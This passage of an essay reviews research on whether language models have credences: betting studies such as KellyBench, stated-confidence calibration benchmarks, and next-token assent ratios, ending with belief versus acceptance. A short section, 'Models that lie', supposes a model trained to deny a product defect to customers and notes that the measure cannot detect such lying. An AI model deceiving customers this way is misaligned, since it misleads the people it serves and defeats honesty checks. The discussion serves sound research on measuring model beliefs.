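| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% | 0.5005 to 0.505 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% | 0.505 to 0.52 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The formula also assumes one bet at a time, whereas the predictors had to divide one bankroll among 150 bets in each round. In the first round, this allowed an average stake of only about 6,700. Todasco also told them to maximise their final balance, not its logarithm. An agent that cared only about its expected balance would stake the limit on the nine or ten predictions it was most confident in and close to the minimum on all the others. It could stake 1 on a prediction despite a credence of 0.9, because other predictions seemed safer.

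The order of the stakes is more informative than their size, but it can also mislead. The average bankroll grew from 1 million to 4.3 million before the last round, so the predictors could afford larger bets later on. Their accuracy also rose, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth. Some of the pattern in the table may therefore come from comparing early bets with late ones. Not all of it can, since the largest bets were right far more often than the average bet in the last round. In one round, Qwen also staked a single coin on each of its 150 predictions, and these make up about a sixth of the smallest bets.

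The stakes are still reasonable evidence that these models can separate safer predictions from riskier ones. It is unclear whether betting reveals this ability better than a direct question does, because the models in the control condition answered only yes or no, without giving a probability.

### Betting against a market

In a market, unlike in Todasco's bets, the price differs from question to question. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They measured each model's belief in two ways. First, they asked the model to state a probability after some analysis. Second, they made it answer T or F and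 divided the probability of T by the combined probability of T and F. This second measure is a next-token probability and may not be a credence at all.

In a separate prompt, each model was told the market's probability and had to bet part of an imaginary $100 on Yes or No. The market's probability sets the price of a bet on Yes, so an agent should bet on Yes if its credence is above that probability and on No if it is below. Risk aversion may reduce how much the agent bets, but it doesn't change which side it bets on.

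The models often bet against the side their measured beliefs favoured. No model bet on the favoured side more than 79% of the time under either measure, and the GPT models bet against it in a majority of cases. The models also sized their bets poorly. When prompted to maximise the logarithm of their wealth, most models placed bets that were further from the best bet, given their own measured beliefs, than a bet of zero would have been.

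Pal and colleagues checked whether the models could do the task at all by asking them to bet on a fair coin when the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%. Every model except Gemma chose the right side each time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got every stake right. GPT-4o's correct bets also make it less likely that its 1:1 answers came from a general inability to handle bets, although these prompts stated prices as probabilities and allowed the model to reason. One worked example in the prompt was wrong. With a credence of 15% in Yes and a market probability of 25%, the Kelly criterion gives a stake of $40 on No, not $13.30.

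The mismatch is hard to explain as interference, even if seeing the market's probability changed the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in Yes and then sees a market at 0.45. If it takes the market seriously, its credence might fall to 0.55, but it should still bet on Yes. It should bet on No only if its credence falls below 0.45.

Random variation could explain some cases, especially where the belief and the price were close. A model might estimate 0.47 in one conversation and 0.44 in the next, with the market at 0.454. But random variation doesn't seem to be the main cause, because it should also make a model's bets vary from one betting prompt to another. Instead, the sides a model chose when told to maximise its money correlated at around 85–90% with those it chose when told to maximise the logarithm of its money. Something fairly stable other than the measured belief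 seems to have guided the bets. It could have been a habit, such as a preference for betting on No, or a different estimate that the model formed after seeing the market's probability. Comparing each bet with the estimate made in the same conversation would help to distinguish these explanations.

Good calibration did not remove the mismatch. Pal and colleagues measured calibration on 127 questions with known outcomes and compared it with how closely each model's bets followed its beliefs. For the T-or-F measure, the better-calibrated models tended to follow their beliefs less closely, with rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 under the two goals. For stated probabilities, the correlations were slightly positive, at 0.25 and 0.11. With only seven models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that calibration either worsens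 or reduces the mismatch. We therefore can't assume that a model will bet on its forecasts just because they are well calibrated.

Newer betting studies often report profits, which test credences less directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Forecasting* that recent benchmarks find a substantial gap between the quality of models' probabilities and their trading results. But an agent can bet exactly in line with its credences and still lose money if the market's probabilities are better. In other studies, the model doesn't choose its bets. In the simulated markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), a fixed rule places a bet whenever the model's stated confidence exceeds the price and calculates the stake from the difference. Because these bets are derived from the stated confidence, they can't provide independent evidence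 of the model's credence.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker et al., 2026) let language models choose their own bets. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season five times, using statistical models they built themselves. All five lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, mainly because their predictions were worse than the bookmakers' odds. Many also failed to stake as they had planned. Nearly all discussed the Kelly criterion, but in 7 of the 25 runs the model wrote code for it and never used that code when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, failed to call it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

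In another case, a model deliberately set aside what it took to be the answer. The matches had already taken place and a model might remember the scores, so Grady and colleagues told the models to follow a rule-based strategy and said they would be banned if they bet on intuition. Before Burnley's match against Manchester City, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew City had won 3–0 but had to base its decisions on a reliable model. It then followed its statistical model's recommendation. The instructions kept GPT-5.4 from betting on its own credence in a City win, whatever that credence was.

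## What does a probability stated by a model tell us?

Asking a model for a probability avoids two of the problems with bets. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the model values a prize, and the model doesn't have to interpret any odds. But a plain question gives the model no incentive to report its credence, even if it has one, so we need some other reason to think the stated probability depends on the model's confidence.

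### Ways of asking

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises earlier work on measuring a model's confidence. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of the token "true" as the model's confidence. Also in 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to write out probabilities, which correlated well with its accuracy. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chatbots' written probabilities were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that written probabilities tend to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express confidence.

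Researchers now commonly ask models to state their confidence, partly because companies often don't let outside researchers see token probabilities. Scale AI, for example, uses each model's stated confidence to compute a calibration error for its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions.

The experimenter can ask the model for a percentage or offer it a scale of phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers, so "somewhat high" became 0.67. The model chose only the phrase, and might have written 80% if asked for a percentage.

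Experimenters also ask about different things. Some ask a model how likely it is that its previous answer is correct, or ask for the probability of every option in a multiple-choice question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers when they didn't add up to 1. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to score but hides any incoherence. Other experimenters ask for forecasts of open events, or ask a model, before it tries a problem, how likely it is to solve it. With any of these questions, the experimenter can tell the model to reason first or to reply at once.

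### How well calibrated are recent models?

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues note that random error alone could produce it. If stated confidence is only loosely related to difficulty, it won't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones.

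In one of their tests, models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then stated the probability that this guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these probabilities with US life tables. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave an average probability of 53.5% when the correct average was 54.2%. Six ordinary chat models gave an average of 66.5% when the correct average was 52.8%.

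The reasoning models did well, but we can learn little about their credences from the test, because the correct number is a population statistic that a model could recall or calculate. The reasoning models gave round numbers 61% of the time, compared with 91% for the chat models, as we would expect if they were calculating.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A single human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

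The near-tie with the volunteer is misleading, because the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every answer. The volunteer roughly halved that score by varying their confidence from question to question, while Gemini reduced its own by only about 28%.

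Testing models on forecasts prevents them from relying on memorised answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. Each model had to answer yes or no and then state its confidence that the answer was "yes". Nel grouped the forecasts by stated probability and averaged the gap between that probability and the share of events that happened. This calibration error was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Nel concludes that additional reasoning makes calibration worse.

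A misunderstanding of the question explains the published figures better. GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once, although just 40% of the events happened. If its yes-or-no answers had matched those probabilities, it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65.3% of the time. It must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that "no". Nel's calculation counts a 90% written after "no" as a 90% probability of "yes", which greatly inflates the error.

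It is fairer to compare GPT-5.2's average confidence in its answers, which was 80.1%, with its accuracy, which was 65.3%. It was still overconfident, but by about 15 points. Claude gave probabilities below 50% for 177 of the 300 questions, so it seems to have read the question as Nel intended. Its average confidence was 73.8% and its accuracy was 69.3%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports almost the same average calibration error for the two models, 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Claude. This is another reason to doubt that reasoning had ruined GPT-5.2's calibration.

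Newer models are still overconfident, some more than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was correct about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one of the study's two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other.

The largest gap between stated probability and success rate comes from a study of research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. The researchers removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's average probability for these was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%.

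Some of this gap probably comes from how the model selected the problems. If its estimates contain random errors, keeping only conjectures rated at 50% or more will favour those it has overrated. The order of the probabilities was more informative than their size. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because there were only nine successes and some relied on the same method, but it illustrates how a stated probability can carry information about success even when it is far too high.

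### Could the numbers be imitation?

As the example of the weather service showed, even a well-calibrated model may only be imitating a calibrated source. Keeling and Street use this possibility to argue against treating a model's reports as evidence that it has credences. When a person says they are 90% sure, we normally take it as evidence that they are. But a language model may say the same words because it was trained to reproduce human text. An actor who says "I'm 90% sure" on stage might happen to be 90% sure, but the line gives us no reason to think so. Keeling and Street therefore set self-reports aside, although they leave open that reports could count as evidence in the right circumstances.

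If a model only imitates human writers, its stated probabilities should be lower on questions that people find difficult. Imitation would be a less likely explanation if the probabilities were also lower on questions that people find easy but the model gets wrong. The conjecture study provides a limited test of this kind, since no human text reported how likely GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was to settle each problem. But the model could have judged from the literature which problems looked tractable to mathematicians. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also acknowledge that stated probabilities may partly reflect the framing of the prompt or a tendency to follow instructions.

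The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are further evidence that calibration is a poor guide to whether a model has credences. They compared six models before and after post-training, asking for a percentage for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. All six were better calibrated before post-training. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, had a calibration error of 0.17 before and 0.41 afterwards as a chatbot. Hofweber and colleagues argued that models without post-training have no beliefs. If they are right, the better-calibrated percentages came from models that had no credences.

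Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed models the same answers either as their own or as a user's. On average, models gave percentages 18 points higher when the answer appeared as their own. This difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. On the scale of phrases, the average difference was 27 points.

Some difference could be reasonable, since a model that is usually right has reason to trust an answer it gave earlier. Imitation is also a plausible explanation, because people who have just given an answer seldom add that it is probably wrong. But the effect also appears in how often a model changes its answer, not just in the numbers it states. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid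 its first answer, and 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it.

### One report and many reports

Keeling and Street also argue that even if a model has credences, its reports don't directly indicate them. Sampling could have produced a different number, so it is a matter of chance whether any one report matches the credence. They conclude that we can't assume a model has a credence of 0.75 whenever it writes 75%.

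Keeling and Street allow that many reports might be better evidence than one. Suppose we ask a model the same question 100 times, and it answers 95% most often and almost always between 93% and 97%. They find it plausible to infer that the model is about 95% sure, provided the settings for sampling tokens don't distort the distribution. They suggest that people may also be disposed to report numbers near their credences, even though any single report is unreliable. So randomness is not a special objection to asking models, since a person who says 70% today might have said 75% an hour later, and we don't conclude that asking people is useless.

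Averaging a model's reports reduces random error but doesn't remove a constant bias. If individual reports vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average of n reports has a standard deviation of 10/√n points, which is 1 point for 100 reports. But if the model adds 18 points whenever it rates its own answer, the average will also be 18 points too high. The average is an accurate estimate of what the model tends to write in response to that prompt, which may or may not be its credence.

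An experimenter can also avoid the randomness by always taking the most probable token. The model then gives the same report each time, but we have no more reason than before to think that the report matches a credence. I think the imitation argument is therefore the more serious of the two.

The average of a model's stated probabilities over many runs can mislead us when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose half the runs reach a conclusion that supports 90% and the other half reach one that supports 30%. The average is 60%, but no run ended with a confidence near 60%.

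The imitation argument is weaker when applied to human reports. People also learn from others how to use phrases such as "90% sure", and their numbers are often badly calibrated. But we have other evidence that a person's reports depend on a state that also guides their actions. For example, someone who is unsure that they locked the door is more likely to go back and check. We would have comparable evidence for a model if its stated confidence predicted what it does in a separate task.

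### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, looked for such a link in a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, a model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated how likely its answer was to be correct, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentioned the second stage. In that stage, the model saw the question and its answer again and had to either commit, which meant that a fictitious user would see the answer, or abstain, which meant that the user would see "I don't know". "Commitment" here means only this choice. The model didn't have to defend its answer, and the prompt set no penalty for being wrong, although the standard version advised caution.

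The experiment covered eight model configurations, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, and up to four sets of questions. Kumaran calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran then calculated the same score for answers the model committed to versus answers it withheld. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the commitment score averaged 0.16 higher than the correctness score. With a comparison measure based on token probabilities, the two scores did not reliably differ.

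The gap of 0.16 is not in itself evidence against credences. Consider an agent with perfectly calibrated credences that has a credence of 0.9 in half its answers and 0.6 in the other half, and commits only to those at 0.9. Its credences predict commitment perfectly, for a score of 1. They predict correctness less well, because 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones are at 0.9:

score for correctness = 0.6 × 0.8 + ½(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.70

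This agent has a gap of 0.30, almost twice Kumaran's average, even though it reports its credences exactly and acts on them.

Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be mostly noise. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder of the ratings on the ten-step scale still predicted commitment (median score 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

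A mistaken credence could produce the same result. Suppose a familiar name in one of the options makes a model more confident than it should be. It will state a higher number and commit to an answer more often, although its answer is no more likely to be correct. Kumaran doesn't deny that the ratings express a kind of confidence, and notes that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it is badly calibrated.

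The study is more encouraging for our purposes than its title suggests, because the confidence rating a model gave in one prompt predicted whether it would abstain in another. The evidence is less clear for the reasoning models, since both prompts included the same written reasoning, and a doubt expressed there could have both lowered the rating and led the model to abstain.

An experimenter could try to separate credence from readiness to commit by telling the model, before it rates its answer, that an error would be either disastrous or harmless. A model that reports its credence should give about the same number in both cases, even if it commits less often when an error would be disastrous. If the number falls too, it probably reflects readiness to commit. Kumaran found that models abstained less often when the prompt left out the advice to be careful, but that advice came after the models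 had rated their answers, so it couldn't have affected the ratings.

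## Can the probability of answering "yes" serve as the credence?

When a model states a probability or accepts a bet, the experimenter sees only one of the replies it could have given. Hofweber and colleagues propose reading a credence from the next-token probabilities instead. Their Minimal Assent Connection starts from the idea that a model more confident that p should assign a higher probability to answering "yes" when asked "Is it the case that p?" This method doesn't require the model to understand odds, want a prize or describe its own confidence.

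### From "yes" to a ratio

The simplest method takes the credence in p to be the probability of "yes" after the question. This is too low if the model might also agree by writing "yeah" or "indeed". One could tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but that changes the text it is responding to, and Hofweber and colleagues want a method that works on any model as it stands. They therefore calculate the assent probability by adding up the probabilities of all affirmative replies, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

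The assent probability can still be too low, because the model might neither agree nor disagree. It might write that, as an AI language model, it can't discuss the topic. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out and compare assent only with dissent:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, other affirmative replies 0.15, negative replies 0.25 and everything else 0.10. The simplest version counts only "yes" and gives a credence of 0.50. Adding the other affirmative replies raises it to 0.65. The final formula divides this by the total for affirmative and negative replies, 0.90, which gives about 0.72. The formula does not require the model's answers about not-p to mirror its answers about p. Hofweber and colleagues treat that requirement as a norm of rationality, not as part of what a credence is.

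They suggest that using only "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation in practice. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of models' behaviour, had already divided the total probability of several forms of "yes" by the total probability of all forms of "yes" and "no". The T-or-F measure that Pal and colleagues compared with bets has the same structure. The approximation can go wrong when the first word is misleading, as in "No doubt about it", which means yes.

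Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proves a bound on the error from an incomplete list of replies. When only assent and dissent are compared, the ratio is wrong by at most the probability of the omitted replies divided by the full probability of assent and dissent. If the omitted replies have a total probability of 0.03, the error is at most about 0.04 when assent and dissent together have a probability of 0.80, but it can reach 0.15 when they have only 0.20. The ratio is therefore much less reliable for a model that usually avoids the question.

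### Replies that express doubt

Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am sure that p", although these clearly affirm p. A model should write "I am sure" only if its credence is high, and they want to test whether it does. If the probability of writing "I am sure" helped determine the credence, the test would be partly circular.

Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it because it leaves out words such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure". If "yes" counts because it expresses an attitude to p, "unlikely" should count too. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.10 and "unlikely" 0.60. The ratio is 0.75, even though the model's most probable reply is "unlikely".

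We could include these replies by giving each one a value. If "yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "unlikely" as 0.2, the weighted average is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.42. But we chose the 0.2 ourselves, and the calculation treats "yes" as certainty, whereas people often say "yes" when they are only fairly confident. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence it expresses. Excluding hedged replies does little harm when they are rare, but reporting the ratio without them would be misleading when they are common.

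### Models that lie

The account applies only to what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, the belief shown in a model's answers. Suppose developers train a model to deny that their product has a defect, and "yes" has a probability of 0.01 when a customer asks whether it has one. The formula gives a credence of about 0.01 whether the model is lying or sincerely disbelieves that the product has a defect.

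To call the answer a lie, we would need evidence of what the model believes other than the text it produces. Hofweber and colleagues are unsure whether this is possible, and their account doesn't attempt it. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use credences to check whether a model is honest, because the measure already assumes that the model answers honestly. A similar problem arises without any deception if the prompt asks the model to play a character who is wrong about p.

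### A probability about text

Keeling and Street's more basic objection is that credences are assigned to propositions, but next-token probabilities are assigned to tokens. The Minimal Assent Connection partly answers this, because the question supplies a proposition and the formula groups replies by meaning. Dixon uses a medical prompt worded in two ways to show why grouping helps. A model might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one wording, and 0.20 and 0.40 under the other. The more probable phrase changes, but the total for urgent action is 0.60 both times.

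Grouping the replies doesn't remove every effect of the question's wording. Dixon tested two small GPT models on 24 simulated scenarios, after fitting a conversion from word probabilities to the correct probabilities. When Dixon paraphrased the prompt, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers lowered these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%, so the order of the information mattered more than paraphrasing in this test.

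Even a perfectly stable number might be only a prediction about text, like the high probability of "grandmother" in the fairy tale. If the question "Is it the case that the Earth is flat?" appears in the minutes of a flat-earth society, a good text predictor should give "yes" a high probability. Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry themselves and answer it by arguing that rewarding truthful replies in post-training can give a model beliefs.

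But a reward for truth doesn't make the probability of "yes" match a degree of confidence. Suppose a model has a credence of c in p and answers "yes" with probability s and "no" otherwise. If training rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, the expected reward is:

cs + (1 − c)(1 − s) = (1 − c) + (2c − 1)s

Whenever c is above one half, the reward is greatest at s = 1. Models with credences of 0.6 and 0.95 should therefore both answer "yes" every time, so the ratio would be 1 for each.

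Pre-training works differently. If the next token is "yes" in a fraction c of similar texts and "no" in the rest, the average cross-entropy loss is:

−c ln s − (1 − c) ln(1 − s)

This is smallest when s = c, so pre-training encourages graded probabilities, but they measure how often "yes" follows. Rewarding correct answers makes the probabilities depend on whether "yes" is correct, and tends to push them towards 0 or 1. Developers often also penalise large departures from the pre-trained model, which may preserve some intermediate probabilities. The ratio could then still rise with the model's confidence, but we would have no reason to read a ratio of 0.72 as a credence of 0.72.

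The experiments in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fit this account. They tested whether the total probability that Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models gave to answers with the same meaning matched how often those answers were correct. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, including some with under a billion parameters. Post-training could destroy this calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for written percentages, so the same awkward result applies to the Minimal Assent Connection.

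### Temperature and sampling

The ratio also depends on the temperature, like the answer frequencies discussed earlier. If "yes" is three times as probable as "no" at a temperature of 1, it is 3^(1/T) times as probable at a temperature of T. With no other replies to count, the supposed credence is:

3^(1/T) / (3^(1/T) + 1)

At temperatures of 1, 2 and 0.5, this gives the same 0.75, 0.63 and 0.90 as before. The result approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, and 0.5 as the temperature becomes very high.

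Keeling and Street favour the training temperature because the model's errors at that setting determine how its weights change, so the resulting probabilities are the ones it has learned. They use this argument to defend inferring credences from repeated answers, but it also applies to reading the ratio directly.

Grouping replies by meaning gives another reason to use a temperature of 1. Suppose a model gives "yes", "yeah", "sure" and "no" a probability of 0.25 each. The four words stay equally probable at every temperature, so the ratio is always 0.75. If the model instead agreed only with "yes", at a probability of 0.75, the ratio would be 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5. At any temperature other than 1, the result therefore depends on how many words the model uses to agree, which is unrelated to its confidence.

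An experimenter without access to the probabilities has to estimate them by asking the question many times, and the sampling method can also distort the estimate. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. If "yes" has a probability of 0.65 and the threshold is 0.6, that set contains only "yes", so the model gives the same answer every time. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and has the same effect when k is 1. Keeling and Street recommend top-p sampling with a threshold of 1, which keeps the whole distribution. Even without these distortions, the estimate could still reflect how likely the word "yes" is to come next in the text, rather than how confident the model is that the claim is true.

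### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model normally writes some reasoning before it answers a question. The next-token probabilities right after the question are therefore for the first token of the reasoning, and can't directly provide the ratio. One solution is to skip the reasoning, as *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) does for several Qwen models by putting an empty reasoning block in the prompt immediately before the query. The resulting probabilities describe how the model answers without reasoning, which may be quite different from how it answers in normal use.

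The experimenter could instead measure the probability of "yes" after the model has reasoned. But by then the model may already have written that p is true. A probability of 0.99 would then show that the answer is very likely to agree with the written conclusion, but not how confident the model was in that conclusion.

Because the definition allows long replies, we could also count any stretch of reasoning that ends in "yes" as an assent. The assent probability is then an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

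assent = sum of P(reasoning) × P("yes" after that reasoning)

No one can calculate this sum in full, but an experimenter can estimate it by running the model many times. If 70 of 100 runs end in "yes" and 30 in "no", the estimated ratio is 0.70. But as with an average of stated probabilities, none of the runs may have ended with a confidence near 0.70.

Agreement between runs can also be a poor guide to accuracy, since every run might make the same mistake. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that pre-trained models were calibrated on mathematics questions when they answered immediately, but became miscalibrated when they reasoned first. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes to improve calibration with training that rewards correct runs for agreeing with one another and incorrect runs for disagreeing. Such training could make agreement a better predictor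 of correctness by changing how the model's answers vary, without first measuring how confident the model was.

### Better predictions and credences

Dixon also compared probabilities derived from a model's possible replies with probabilities the same model printed as numbers. The test used 200 short market commentaries, compiled from Federal Reserve data on share prices, volatility, Treasury yields and credit spreads. The model had to judge whether the evidence in each commentary favoured taking risk in US shares, favoured avoiding it, was mixed, or was insufficient. Dixon grouped the possible replies by meaning into these four answers, which extends the method of comparing assent with dissent beyond two answers.

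The most probable answer matched the reference answer for 88.5% of the commentaries when Dixon used the reply probabilities, and for 81.5% with the printed ones. The difference is seven points, or 14 commentaries, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 12.6 points. The reply probabilities also had better Brier scores. Dixon concludes that asking a model to print a probability discards information in its distribution over replies.

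The reference answers came from a manual audit of what the evidence supported, not from later market movements. The result therefore shows that the reply probabilities agreed better with careful human classifications. The experiment didn't independently measure the model's own confidence, so it can't show whether the reply probabilities agreed better with that too.

A more accurate number can be a worse measure of a credence. An overconfident person's sincere reports are badly calibrated, but they measure that person's credences better than more accurate numbers would. The time a person takes to answer might also predict their accuracy better than their stated confidence does, but we wouldn't conclude that their response time is their credence.

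Dixon's simulated scenarios, where the correct probabilities were known exactly, give a further reason for caution. Dixon measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible answers. The entropy of the raw word probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct probabilities. After Dixon applied the conversion, fitted on other scenarios, the correlation was 0.74. The raw probabilities evidently contained useful information, but they didn't directly show the right degree of uncertainty. The converted numbers are estimates of the correct probabilities, and Dixon explicitly does not claim that they reveal a model's "true belief".

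To support reading the ratio as a credence, an experimenter would need to show that it predicts the model's other responses. On Hofweber and colleagues' description of credence, a belief with a higher credence should be harder to give up in the face of new evidence, which an experimenter could test. Stated probabilities already have some support of this kind. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance of a latent belief inferred from many responses. A stated probability may therefore predict the model's responses well even if it agrees less well with an outside reference.

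## Do elicited odds measure what a model accepts rather than what it believes?

When GPT-5.4 bet on Burnley's match against Manchester City, it wrote that it knew City had won 3–0 and then bet as if it didn't. Its betting quotient would have been a badly wrong measure of its credence, even if it understood the price perfectly and cared only about its average winnings, because it had adopted a premise for the task. Philosophers call this acceptance, treating a proposition as a premise for deciding or reasoning in some context, whether or not one believes it. If models do this whenever someone offers them a bet, their odds may reflect only the premises they have adopted.

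### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in "Belief and Acceptance" (1989) and developed the distinction in a 1992 book. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when one considers the matter, and accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. We can choose such policies, but we usually can't choose what feels true. For example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and build the defence on that premise while feeling sure that the client is guilty.

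Michael Bratman's "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992) connects acceptance with planning. Suppose a builder has a range of cost estimates for each job. She must not run out of money halfway through, so she plans on the highest figure in every range, although she doesn't believe that every job will cost that much. If a friend offered her a bet on the total cost, she would bet according to what she expects it to be.

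Lennertz quotes four contrasts that Bratman draws between belief and acceptance. What we accept can reasonably vary between contexts, whereas belief doesn't depend on context. Acceptance can depend on practical considerations that are not evidence, whereas belief aims at the truth. We can directly choose what we accept, but we don't normally have this control over what we believe. Our beliefs should fit together, but what we accept in one context needn't fit with what we accept in another. For example, a builder can plan on the highest costs when she applies for a loan and on average costs when she compares two designs, without contradicting herself.

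There are still limits on what it is reasonable to accept. In one of Lennertz's examples, someone calculates where a water balloon will land by accepting Newton's laws, while believing that a later theory is true, because the Newtonian calculation is simpler and gives practically the same answer. Accepting that there is no gravity would make the calculation simpler still, but the answer would be useless. Lennertz borrows from the philosopher Facundo Alonso the idea that acceptance aims at guidance that is sensible given one's ends.

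Other philosophers use "acceptance" differently. Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a scientific theory commits one to a research programme, and Lennertz notes that this makes acceptance much more stable than it is for Bratman. Patrick Maher uses the word for the state that a sincere assertion expresses, so the lawyer would not accept the client's innocence in his sense. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) treats a claim as accepted when its probability is above a high threshold that depends on the stakes, so the lawyer would not accept the client's innocence in this sense either. For example, if no bet under consideration goes beyond 10 to 1, a probability above 0.9 is in practice the same as certainty.

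"Accepting a bet" uses "accept" in yet another sense, meaning only to agree to the bet. Lennertz avoids the phrase for this reason in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022).

### The argument from acceptance

No one seems to have argued in detail that bets show only what language models accept. But we can construct an argument from Cohen's and Bratman's accounts:

1. A bet in a prompt asks the model to choose under a role, a goal and payoffs that the prompt sets.
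2. What guides such a choice is whatever the agent accepts for the task.
3. What an agent accepts can differ from its credence.
4. Nothing in the procedure makes the two agree.
5. Therefore, the odds measure what the model accepts, which may not be its credence.

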